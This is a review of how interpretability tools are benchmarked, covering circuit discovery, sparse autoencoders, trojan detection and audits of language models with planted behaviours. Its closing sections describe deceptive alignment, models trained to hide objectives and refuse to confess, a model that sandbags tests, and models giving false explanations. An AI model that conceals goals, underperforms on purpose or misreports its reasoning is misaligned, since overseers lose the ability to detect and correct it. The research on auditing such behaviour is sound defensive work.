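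These networks, which Friedman and colleagues call Transformer Programs, performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size on tasks including sorting, text classification and finding names in text, although the discrete choices made training harder. Ordinary software tools also work on the programs. Friedman and colleagues traced errors with a Python debugger, and *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) cites software that verifies such programs by translating them into logical formulas.

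Nobody writes the mechanism of a Transformer Program in advance, so using these models as test cases would partly answer Casper's objection that people choose tasks whose mechanisms they can guess. But they share most of the peculiarities that could make a tool's results on Tracr models misleading, including separate variables and all-or-nothing attention. They also don't show what a network would learn without these restrictions.

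### Finding programs in ordinary transformers

Huang and colleagues looked for programs in small GPT-2-style transformers trained without such restrictions. Their method first translates the whole network into a version of RASP that uses ordinary softmax attention, which can weight positions unequally. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace every layer normalisation.

In the first layer, for example, each position starts with the sum of a token vector **e** and a position vector **p**. If *M* is the matrix a head uses to compare positions, its score for positions *i* and *j* is

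(**e**ᵢ + **p**ᵢ)ᵀ*M*(**e**ⱼ + **p**ⱼ) = **e**ᵢᵀ*M***e**ⱼ + **e**ᵢᵀ*M***p**ⱼ + **p**ᵢᵀ*M***e**ⱼ + **p**ᵢᵀ*M***p**ⱼ.

The four terms compare tokens with tokens, tokens with positions, positions with tokens, and positions with positions. If only the first term matters, and it is large only when the two tokens are the same, the head does the same thing as a line of RASP that selects matching tokens.

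This translation quickly becomes unmanageable. A first layer with four heads produces enough combinations to leave eleven variables, so each head in the second layer could need 121 terms instead of four. Huang and colleagues therefore remove every part they can without changing the network's behaviour much, then try to replace the remaining learned matrices and functions with simple operations from a library. They accept the result if its predictions match the network's on at least 90 per cent of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the predictions agree at every position that was scored in training.

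The recovered programs include one that finds the most common symbol by comparing counts, one that copies text using an induction head, and one that checks brackets by counting them. They are stronger evidence than matching outputs alone because the researchers derived each program from the network's weights. A program can still disagree with the network on up to a tenth of the inputs, and the parts the researchers removed could matter on those inputs.

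The method failed on networks that could not handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks rely on more entangled mechanisms that don't resemble programs. The method itself may be partly responsible, since they found that its assumption about layer normalisation tends to hold for networks that generalise to longer inputs. But their explanation fits Casper's transformer, which memorised the shapes of two regions. Its inputs were always two numbers from a fixed range, so the task never required a rule that would work on longer inputs.

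## Whether known circuits can rank circuit-discovery methods

Circuit-discovery methods automatically search a network for the components and connections that perform a task. Compiled and semi-synthetic transformers are convenient for comparing these methods because researchers already know the circuit and can check a method's answer connection by connection. The comparison is useful only if methods that do well on these transformers also do well on language models.

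### How the methods search

Every component of a transformer can read what earlier components added to the residual stream, so each pairing of an earlier component with a later one is a possible connection. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has about 32,000 of these connections. To test one, a circuit-discovery method replaces the value it carries with zero, or with the value from another input, and measures how much the model's output changes.

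Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which tests connections one at a time, starting at the output and working backwards. Let *H* be what remains of the network, and *D*(*H*) the average KL divergence between its predictions and the full network's. ACDC permanently removes a connection *e* if

*D*(*H* without *e*) − *D*(*H*) < *τ*,

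where the user chooses the threshold *τ*. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The order of the tests can matter, because ACDC judges each connection in a network it has already pruned. If two connections carry the same information, removing the first does little harm, so ACDC drops it. The second then becomes essential, and ACDC keeps it.

Subnetwork probing considers all the components together. It gives each one a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 and passes on

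*m* × (normal activation) + (1 − *m*) × (replacement activation).

Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the predictions close to the original ones, with a penalty for each component kept. The method then rounds every mask to 0 or 1. A later version, edge subnetwork probing, has a mask for each connection.

ACDC needs at least one run of the model per connection, which becomes slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates every effect at once. If component *u* outputs **a** on the normal input and **a**′ on the altered one, the estimated effect of its connection to component *v* is

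(**a** − **a**′) · ∂*M*/∂**v**,

where *M* measures the model's performance and **v** is the input to *v*. This is the change in the activation multiplied by the slope of *M*. EAP then keeps the connections with the largest estimates. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it takes two forward passes through the model and one backward pass.

The slope at one point can poorly predict the effect of a large change. Suppose *M* rises with an activation *a* until *a* reaches 1, then stays flat, so *M* = min(*a*, 1). If *a* is 3 on the normal input and 0 on the altered one, the swap lowers *M* by 1. But the slope at *a* = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two values. At 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. Multiplying by the change of 3 gives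 an estimated drop of 1.2, much closer to the true drop of 1.

### How researchers score the answer

The size of the circuit a method returns depends on its threshold. To avoid choosing a threshold, researchers usually compute the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve plots the share of true connections the method has found against the share of false ones it has included, as the circuit grows.

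Suppose a network has five connections, A to E, and only A and B belong to the circuit. A method ranks the connections in the order A, C, B, D, E.

| Connections kept | True ones found | False ones included |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| A, C | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| A, C, B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| A, C, B, D | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| All five | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The curve is at ½ for the first third of the horizontal axis and at 1 for the rest, so the area is

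⅓ × ½ + ⅔ × 1 = ⅚, or about 0.83.

This equals the chance that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

ACDC and subnetwork probing don't rank connections, so researchers run them at many settings and join the results into a curve. Conmy and colleagues assumed the worst performance between any two points, so a method that returns only a few different circuits can score well below 0.5 without being worse than random guessing.

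The area under the curve can also make a method look better than it is on a large network. Researchers traced by hand the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification (IOI), the "Mary and John" task that is also in InterpBench. Conmy and colleagues' version of this circuit has 1,041 connections, and wrongly including just 3 per cent of the network's other connections would nearly double its size.

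### The first test on compiled transformers

Conmy and colleagues used two Tracr models and three hand-traced circuits in language models. At the level of detail they used, the circuit in the `frac_prevs` model has 10 connections, and the circuit in the other Tracr model, which reverses a list, has 15. They replaced activations with either zeros or the activations from another input in the same dataset. When they used another input, they also had to randomise the position codes, because otherwise no method could detect components that depend only on position. The table gives the areas under the curve.

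| Program | Replacement values | ACDC | Subnetwork probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `frac_prevs` | Another input | 0.679 | 0.525 |
| List reversal | Another input | 0.200 | 0.193 |
| `frac_prevs` | Zero | 1.000 | 0.829 |
| List reversal | Zero | 1.000 | 0.801 |

When outputs were replaced with zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. Using zeros made this easier, because idle components in a compiled model already output zero, so replacing their output changes nothing. Swapping in values from another input can't reveal a connection that carries the same value on every input, which may explain some of the low scores.

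On the language models, zeros made ACDC worse. Its score on IOI fell from 0.869 with values from other inputs to 0.539 with zeros. Someone who had tuned ACDC on the compiled models would therefore have chosen the wrong setting for GPT-2.

The results didn't settle whether ACDC was better than subnetwork probing. When both methods used KL divergence and took replacement values from other inputs, ACDC scored about 0.05 higher on each of the three language-model tasks. When they used each task's own performance measure instead of KL divergence, subnetwork probing scored higher on two of the three, including Greater-Than, by 0.812 to 0.461. In that task, GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. On list reversal, the scores published by Conmy and colleagues show that an older method, which ranks components by gradients, outscored ACDC by 0.577 to 0.200 when the replacement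 values came from other inputs, although they write that ACDC was the best method on this task.

The hand-traced circuits used as answer keys for the language-model tasks were unreliable as well, so a method could score worse for correctly disagreeing with them. Conmy and colleagues expected these circuits to include unnecessary connections and miss important ones. Gupta and colleagues later found that some components outside the IOI circuit affect GPT-2's answers more than some inside it.

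To check for false discoveries, Conmy and colleagues also ran the methods on networks with scrambled weights, where subnetwork probing was somewhat more prone than ACDC to find "circuits". All the methods tended to miss components that make the right answer less likely, since they select for components that improve performance.

Thurnherr and Scheurer had language models write RASP programs for *TracrBench* (2024), a collection of 121 compiled transformers. The language models of the time did much worse on harder programs. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing methods but not for developing them, because it is small and compiled weights differ so much from trained ones.

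### A clearer ranking on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main InterpBench models. ACDC scored lower on most of these models than on the compiled originals, which suggests the trained versions are harder. The table compares ACDC with the other four methods. The effect size is the chance that ACDC's score on a random model is higher than the other method's score on a random model, so 0.5 means no difference.

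| ACDC compared with | Effect size | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 |

ACDC clearly beat ordinary subnetwork probing, which the earlier test could not establish. It was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, and plain EAP came last. Syed, Rager and Conmy had instead found that EAP outperformed ACDC.

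Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is substantially better than both kinds of subnetwork probing, but its effect size of 0.541 against edge subnetwork probing is below the range they label "small". They name the Mann–Whitney test, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. With 16 scores per method, that test would give a *p*-value of about 0.7 for this effect, not the published 0.028. The published values fit a paired test, which compares two methods on the same model. If they used a paired test, ACDC had a fairly consistent but very slight advantage over edge subnetwork probing.

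The scoring also put ordinary subnetwork probing at a disadvantage. The method selects components, so Gupta and colleagues counted every connection between two selected components as part of its answer. A circuit may use two components without using the connection between them, and the method's score is then lowered for a connection it did not specifically select. ACDC did worse than every other method except EAP on a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, a result that remains unexplained.

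The leading methods may now be too close for InterpBench to separate. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a faster method on the same 16 models, measuring error as the number of connections that would have to be added to or removed from each proposed circuit to match the true one. The new method had the same average error as EAP-IG on 11 models and differed by at most one connection on the other five. Both averaged a little over two errors per model, mostly missed connections.

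### Whether tiny gradients distorted the ranking

Gupta and colleagues suspected that tiny gradients in their models, possibly a by-product of training, had hurt the performance of subnetwork probing and EAP but not of ACDC, which measures effects directly. If so, the ranking partly reflects how they made the models.

Small gradients alone wouldn't hurt EAP. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, every estimate would shrink equally and the connections would keep the same order. The order changes only if some gradients shrink more than others, as when an activation reaches a flat part of the curve. EAP-IG is designed for that case, and it did well.

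The choice of performance measure may have contributed to the problem as much as the training did. For classification tasks, Gupta and colleagues ran EAP on the cross-entropy loss, which is close to its minimum when a model is confident and correct. If the model gives the correct label a probability *p*, the slope of the loss with respect to that label's score is *p* − 1. At 99.99 per cent confidence, the slope is only −0.0001, even though removing an important connection might make the answer wrong. Syed, Rager and Conmy had warned that EAP fails when this slope is zero, and avoided KL divergence for that reason.

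The subnetwork-probing results suggest that gradients are not the whole explanation. The edge version nearly matched ACDC, even though it also learns its masks by gradient descent. The ordinary version's weaker results may therefore be due more to how Gupta and colleagues converted its components into connections.

Gradient methods have done better on other models with known answers. *Pando* planted decision rules in 720 fine-tuned language models and gave an AI agent the output of various tools to help it predict the models' decisions. When the models gave no explanations or misleading ones, gradient-based attribution raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. This tested whether the tools could identify the relevant parts of an input, not whether they could recover a circuit.

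### The same methods on language models

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides the most direct check on whether a ranking of methods carries over from a model with a known circuit to ordinary language models. The researchers tested the methods on IOI in four language models and in an InterpBench-style model they trained on a simplified IOI circuit. They left out ACDC, so they did not test whether the main result from InterpBench carries over.

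Without a known circuit, they had to score the language models differently. They measured a circuit's faithfulness, or how much of the model's performance survives when activations from an altered input replace everything outside it. If *M*(*C*) is the performance of circuit *C*, *M*(*N*) is the full network's, and *M*(∅) is what remains when the replacement covers everything, then

*f*(*C*) = [*M*(*C*) − *M*(∅)] / [*M*(*N*) − *M*(∅)].

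A value of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the full network. Mueller and colleagues calculated *f* for circuits of many sizes and averaged its distance from 1,

∫₀¹ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*,

where *C*ₖ contains a fraction *k* of the connections. Lower is better.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
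| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| EAP-IG, between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Neuron patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
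| Neuron patching with IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Some of the ranking on the known circuit carried over to language models. EAP-IG between activations was the best method on the known circuit and at or near the top on all four language models. Neuron patching, which estimates the effects of neurons instead of connections, did badly throughout. Plain EAP was no longer far behind, and scored between the two versions of EAP-IG on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues measured performance by the difference between the scores of two answers, which does not flatten out as cross-entropy does. EAP's better result therefore fits the suspicion that its last place on InterpBench was partly an artefact of cross-entropy, although the models and inputs also differed.

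Other methods ranked very differently on the known circuit and on language models. Exact patching, which measures the effect of replacing each connection separately, was worse than random on the known circuit but best on GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that the separate effects may not predict the effect of replacing many connections at once. The information flow routes method keeps a connection if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, without replacing anything. It matched one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but was worse than random on Gemma and Llama.

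A rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship. Across the ten methods, excluding random scores, the ranking on the known circuit has a correlation of −0.03 with the ranking on GPT-2 Small and 0.65 with the ranking on Qwen. The rankings on the two language models have a correlation of 0.47. Exact patching accounts for much of their disagreement, and without it their correlation rises to 0.89. But the known circuit's correlations with GPT-2 Small and Qwen are then only 0.35 and 0.58.

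These figures are rough because they come from one model with a known circuit. Random scores should average 0.5 on that model, but three runs averaged 0.44, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The evidence supports using known circuits to rule out some weak methods and find candidates worth trying on language models, but not to choose between the leading methods by their scores.

Rankings also change between tasks in the same language model. *IBCircuit* (2026) introduces a method that recovered the hand-traced IOI circuit better than its rivals but did worse than ACDC on Greater-Than. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well in a competition on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

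### Problems with the yardstick for language models

When the two rankings disagree, the one based on faithfulness may be wrong. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness favours methods that search with the same kind of replacement values as the final test. EAP did slightly better with average or learned values than with values from altered inputs on the known circuit, but about ten times worse on GPT-2 Small.

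In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness itself on ten InterpBench models and four language-model tasks. They started with a known or hand-traced circuit and swapped some of its connections for others to produce many circuits of the same size. They compared each circuit's faithfulness with how often it gave the full model's answers on new inputs. When measuring this agreement with the full model, they always replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other inputs.

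Faithfulness was often higher for the circuit that matched fewer of the full model's answers. The problem was worst when faithfulness was measured by replacing activations with zeros. In a model that swaps neighbouring items in a list, the wrong circuit scored higher in 72 per cent of comparisons involving the true one. These higher-scoring circuits matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. When the replacement activations came from other inputs, the error rate for pairs of altered circuits ranged from 0.7 to 16.3 per cent across the ten InterpBench models.

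Geng and colleagues found the same problem in circuits that real methods had discovered. On the four language-model tasks, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs for ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and edge subnetwork probing. They attribute this to the replacements, which give the remaining components inputs they would not normally receive. When they restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the ranking reversed in 96.

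Their standard for a better circuit has a similar weakness, since it also involves replacing everything outside the circuit and checking only the answers, and different mechanisms can produce the same answers. But when faithfulness ranks an altered circuit far above the true one, knowing the true circuit lets researchers show that the scoring is faulty, which they couldn't establish as firmly on an ordinary language model.

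### Sparse autoencoders on synthetic features

For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which InterpBench is too simple to test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a test without any network at all. They generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features packed into 768 dimensions. If **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *c*ᵢ its strength and **b** a constant, each activation is

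**a** = Σ *c*ᵢ**d**ᵢ + **b**,

with about 34 features active at a time. To imitate real data, they made some features much more common than others, let some tend to appear together, and arranged many in hierarchies. A feature for "golden retriever", for example, could be active only when one for "dog" was.

SAE developers often measure how accurately an SAE reconstructs the original activations, but it can do this well without finding the true features. If two perpendicular features nearly always appear together at equal strength, one learned direction halfway between them reconstructs most activations, but its cosine similarity with either feature is only 0.71. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the true directions, so they could match learned features to real ones and measure the similarity directly. They also checked whether each learned feature was active at the right times.

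Matryoshka SAEs force the first part of the feature list to reconstruct the activations on its own. They recovered the true features best, though not perfectly, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the activations well by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the true ones.

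This ranking agrees with earlier results on language models, where Matryoshka SAEs also scored well on practical tests despite poor reconstruction, while Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed well but scored poorly on those tests. This agreement is better evidence of transfer than researchers have for circuit discovery. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso already knew the language-model results when they reproduced the ranking, so they have not yet predicted one. Their data also relies on the same assumption as SAEs, that features are directions that add together.

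*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data to check whether the usual scores for SAEs on language models track how well the SAEs recover true features. Ranking SAEs against one another also does not show whether any of them is worth using. In a second part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for where a language model stores a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, and tested each proposed location with interchange interventions. For the answer position in Gemma 2, interventions on SAE features succeeded 54 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63 per cent for the model's ordinary dimensions and 76 per cent for directions trained to find the variable.

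## Whether finding planted behaviours predicts finding natural faults

An engineer looking for a natural fault doesn't know whether the network has one, which output it affects or what triggers it. The researchers supplied much of this information in the trojan tests, so a tool that succeeds in them may not find natural faults. Casper and colleagues also ran one of their tools on an ordinary classifier with nothing planted in it. Other researchers have since planted hidden behaviours in language models, which raises the same doubt.

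### What makes a trojan easier to find

Planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the output. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues measure a feature's strength by how much a network learns from one more training example that contains it. Let *g*(*k*) be the network's average score for the training label on new pictures with the feature, after training on *k* examples of it. The feature's strength is then

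*g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

A network trained without poisoned pictures does not respond to the trigger, so *g*(0) is low. If *p* poisoned pictures are enough for the attack to work, *g*(*p*) is high. The average gain per poisoned picture, [*g*(*p*) − *g*(0)]/*p*, must therefore be large when *p* is small.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in equally many training pictures. They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, by training 100,000 classifiers per version on random subsets. The results fitted the assumption for seven versions. For the eighth, extra poisoned pictures made no difference, perhaps because the classifiers had already learned the trigger. The results for that version also fitted once the researchers used smaller subsets.

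However, they see no difference in kind between triggers and natural features. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", although nobody tampered with the training data. An attacker could also paste hats onto some of the cats in a training set, without changing any labels, and later add a hat to other pictures to get them classified as cats. A tool that finds trojans because their triggers are strong should therefore find strong natural features too, but it could miss a fault where the feature is more weakly linked to the output.

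In the trojan benchmark, the patch triggers worked 92 to 98 per cent of the time, while the eight natural-feature triggers, including the four secret ones, worked only 18 to 43 per cent of the time, despite having about twice as many poisoned pictures each. Natural features such as forks and chairs vary more in appearance than a patch does, as the objects behind real faults would. But the weaker link between these triggers and the planted behaviour didn't make them harder to recognise, since people did best on them.

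Weak links may be a bigger problem for automatic trojan detectors. Emily Wenger and colleagues planted trojans by relabelling pictures that already contained the trigger object. Casper reports in his 2023 post *EIS VIII* that several detection methods failed on these trojans.

The information given to the tools and the participants probably made the benchmark much easier than real debugging. Without the target label, an engineer using a synthesis method would have to look through 10,000 pictures, ten for each of the 1,000 labels, and most would show ordinary features of those labels. The surveys also narrowed the possible triggers to eight.

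Entrants who looked for the secret triggers in 2024 also knew the four target labels. Of the five entries, only the two that compared the trojaned network with a clean one named all four triggers, but five entries are too few to prove that the comparison explains their success.

### Faults that nobody planted

The best evidence about natural faults in image classifiers comes from SNAFUE, which searches a large collection of natural pictures for ones that fool a network. Casper and colleagues ran it on an ordinary ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as the one they had trojaned. They looked for copy/paste attacks, in which pasting one natural picture into another makes the network give a particular wrong label.

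The nine known successful attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers came from three earlier papers, three from each. People had designed all nine by hand, using interpretability tools and trial and error. Given the same pairs of labels, SNAFUE found pictures that worked for every pair. Most resembled what people had found, and some revealed features that the earlier papers had missed.

SNAFUE also found that pasting a picture of a cat into an image can make the network label a photocopier as a printer, or an envelope as a carton. Pasting in a picture of a young child can make it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute the envelope and bicycle mistakes to biases in the training pictures. They suspect that other mistakes come from how the network represents things, as when it treats black and white birds like killer whales, or red and orange cars like fiddler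 crabs.

An engineer can confirm a fault like this without an answer key, by pasting different cats into more pictures of photocopiers and checking the network's output. But counting the faults that SNAFUE missed requires an answer key, and that count is the main thing researchers learn from planted trojans.

To see how common such faults are, Casper and colleagues paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, as the source, with the five classes the network most often confused it with, as targets. For each of the 5,000 pairs, SNAFUE supplied ten pictures to paste into random images of the source class. Of these 50,000 pictures, 6.9 per cent made the network choose the target class at least half the time.

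As a control, the researchers cut patches from the middle of pictures of the target class and screened them in the same way. These patches worked at least half the time in 10.4 per cent of cases, compared with 6.9 per cent for SNAFUE. The comparison is a little unfair to SNAFUE, which excludes pictures that the network treats as similar to the target. Some lookalikes still get past this filter, as the African elephants did, so not all of the 6.9 per cent are surprising faults.

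SNAFUE did much worse when the two classes had little in common. Casper and colleagues tried to get pictures of ten kinds of clothing classified as each of ten traffic-related classes, such as fire engines and street signs. They chose these classes because a car that misclassifies a pedestrian could be dangerous. Only one of SNAFUE's 1,000 pictures caused the intended error in at least half of the clothing pictures, although 54 per cent caused it in at least one.

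The weak results could mean that SNAFUE is bad at finding such faults, or that natural pictures seldom cause them. Synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the source pictures, so it can be made to confuse these classes, but this doesn't show that a natural picture could do it. Nearly all the planted trojans connect unrelated things, such as smileys and bullfrogs, so a tool's score on them depends mostly on finding a kind of link that SNAFUE hardly ever found in an ordinary network.

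### Trojans and deceptive alignment

Casper hoped that research on trojans would also help with deceptive alignment, a fault that nobody has a safe way to test for directly. In deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, an AI system has a lasting goal of its own but behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change it. The system must be able to recognise that training is selecting it for a different goal, and must expect that misbehaving would lead to modification.

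In *EIS VIII*, Casper argued that these conditions matter to someone trying to prevent deceptive alignment, but much less to an engineer diagnosing a finished system. That engineer is looking for bad behaviour that has a trigger that is hard to find during development and probably substantial internal circuitry behind it. Many trojans have both features. Casper thought the circuitry might help the engineer. In Christiano's example, nobody can show the model the factors of RSA-2048, but someone might be able to change its activations so that it behaves as if it had seen them.

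Casper acknowledged that people usually plant trojans by poisoning data, which is not how deception would arise. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner went further. Steiner thought the comparison made sense only for a model that behaves normally until it meets one very specific cue, and doubted that most methods for finding trojans would help even then:

- **Reconstructing the trigger.** These methods start from a target label, such as "bullfrog". Nobody knows the equivalent for deception in a complicated model, although sudden attempts to gather resources might be one candidate.
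- **Training a detector.** Researchers can train a classifier to tell many trojaned models from many clean ones. This would be very expensive for large models, and the detector might not recognise a problem that arose without anyone planting it.
- **Looking for unusual statistics.** Some trojans use features that behave differently from the network's ordinary ones. Deception is supposed to come from the model's ordinary reasoning, so it might not stand out.

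A deceptive system might also have no trigger. Steiner imagined one that cares only about people's impressions of it, and acts helpfully or harmfully depending on which better manages those impressions. Its behaviour would never suddenly change, whereas a harmless system might change abruptly for a good reason, such as detecting an asteroid heading for Earth.

Casper agreed with most of this and added the point about gradual behaviour to his post, suggesting that researchers study trojans with subtler effects. He replied that the asteroid case was not a counterexample, because his definition covers only behaviour that people don't want. He also saw working out what deception looks like as a separate problem from diagnosing it. That may be a reasonable way to divide up the research, but it means accepting Steiner's point about the image benchmark, where every synthesis method needed the target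 label to start.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

Tests on language models come closer to the problem Steiner described, because the auditor usually isn't told what the hidden behaviour is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a version of Hubinger's auditing game. They trained a language model to have an objective built around 52 biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

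*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that a team could fail even after tens of hours of researchers' work. It also describes a later game in which auditors had to identify which of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests. Two of them did, but the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

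Games like these provide little evidence about individual tools, because people can't repeat an audit with a different tool once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent that starts afresh every time. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another grows peppier as a conversation goes on.

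They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations or on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. The simpler method trains the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and the tougher one also penalises confessions. With 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods, this produced 56 models.

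The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. This test is easier than a real audit, because the agent knew that someone had planted a behaviour and had ten chances to name it.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone, the black-box baseline. The three best tools also used only the model's inputs and outputs, with another AI model writing many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had the audited model continue plain text outside the usual chat format. It was 53.2 per cent with the tool that made the model write the user's next message, and 51.6 per cent with the one that supplied the first words of the model's answer.

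Five other tools looked inside the model. They included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's activations as if they were the model's final prediction. The table shows how they changed the success rate on average, compared with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confessing | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Simpler | +6.7 points |
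| Conversations | Simpler | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Tougher | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Tougher | −3.8 points |

Individual tools sometimes helped a great deal. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the version trained on documents with the simpler method, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

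Tools could also mislead the agent. One method pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, but the model then often admitted to misbehaviour it had never learned, and the overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. In other runs, the agent misread good evidence from a tool. For example, an automated testing program directly described the peppy model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent took it for sycophancy. Gradual behaviour of the kind Steiner worried about may therefore be hard to identify even when a tool detects it.

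These scores depend on the agent as well as the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the same evidence. They also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering 6 of the 14 behaviours, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the tools work. The models already had some odd behaviours before anyone planted others in them. These are the closest thing in AuditBench to natural faults, but the agent got no credit for reporting them.

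### What a tool adds to the model's own explanation

A tool that looks inside a model may seem useful only because nobody tried a prompt that would have revealed the same information. *Pando* tests for this by controlling what prompting can reveal. Each of its 720 small language models is given ten facts about a case, such as a car's price, colour and horsepower, and answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy the car. Each model learned a randomly chosen decision tree that uses one to four of the facts.

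The researchers trained some models to give only the answer, others to add a truthful reason, and others to add a false reason that cites facts the real rule never uses. In one example about an AI system breaking a safety policy, the real rule depends on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. A truthful model cites these factors, while a deceptive one might say that the user was unauthorised and the request was complex.

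An AI agent sees ten of a model's answers and, in most conditions, the output of one tool on the same ten cases. It proposes a rule, and a second AI model uses the rule to predict the model's answers in 90 other cases. The black-box baseline gets only the ten answers. If *I* is the information a tool's output gives about a new answer, beyond everything the agent already has, then even an ideal agent's accuracy can rise by at most

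√(*I*/2).

A tool that repeats what the model would have said anyway therefore adds nothing. The table gives the percentage of new answers predicted correctly. Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals are about ±2 percentage points.

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (black-box baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
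| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a refined gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees, no AI agent | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they didn't, only the two gradient methods clearly helped among the tools that look inside the model. RelP was better at showing which facts mattered than its accuracy suggests. For models without explanations, it raised the agent's score for naming the right facts from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. The agent often still couldn't work out the exact thresholds, and no method got more than 61 per cent of the answers right for the most complex rules.

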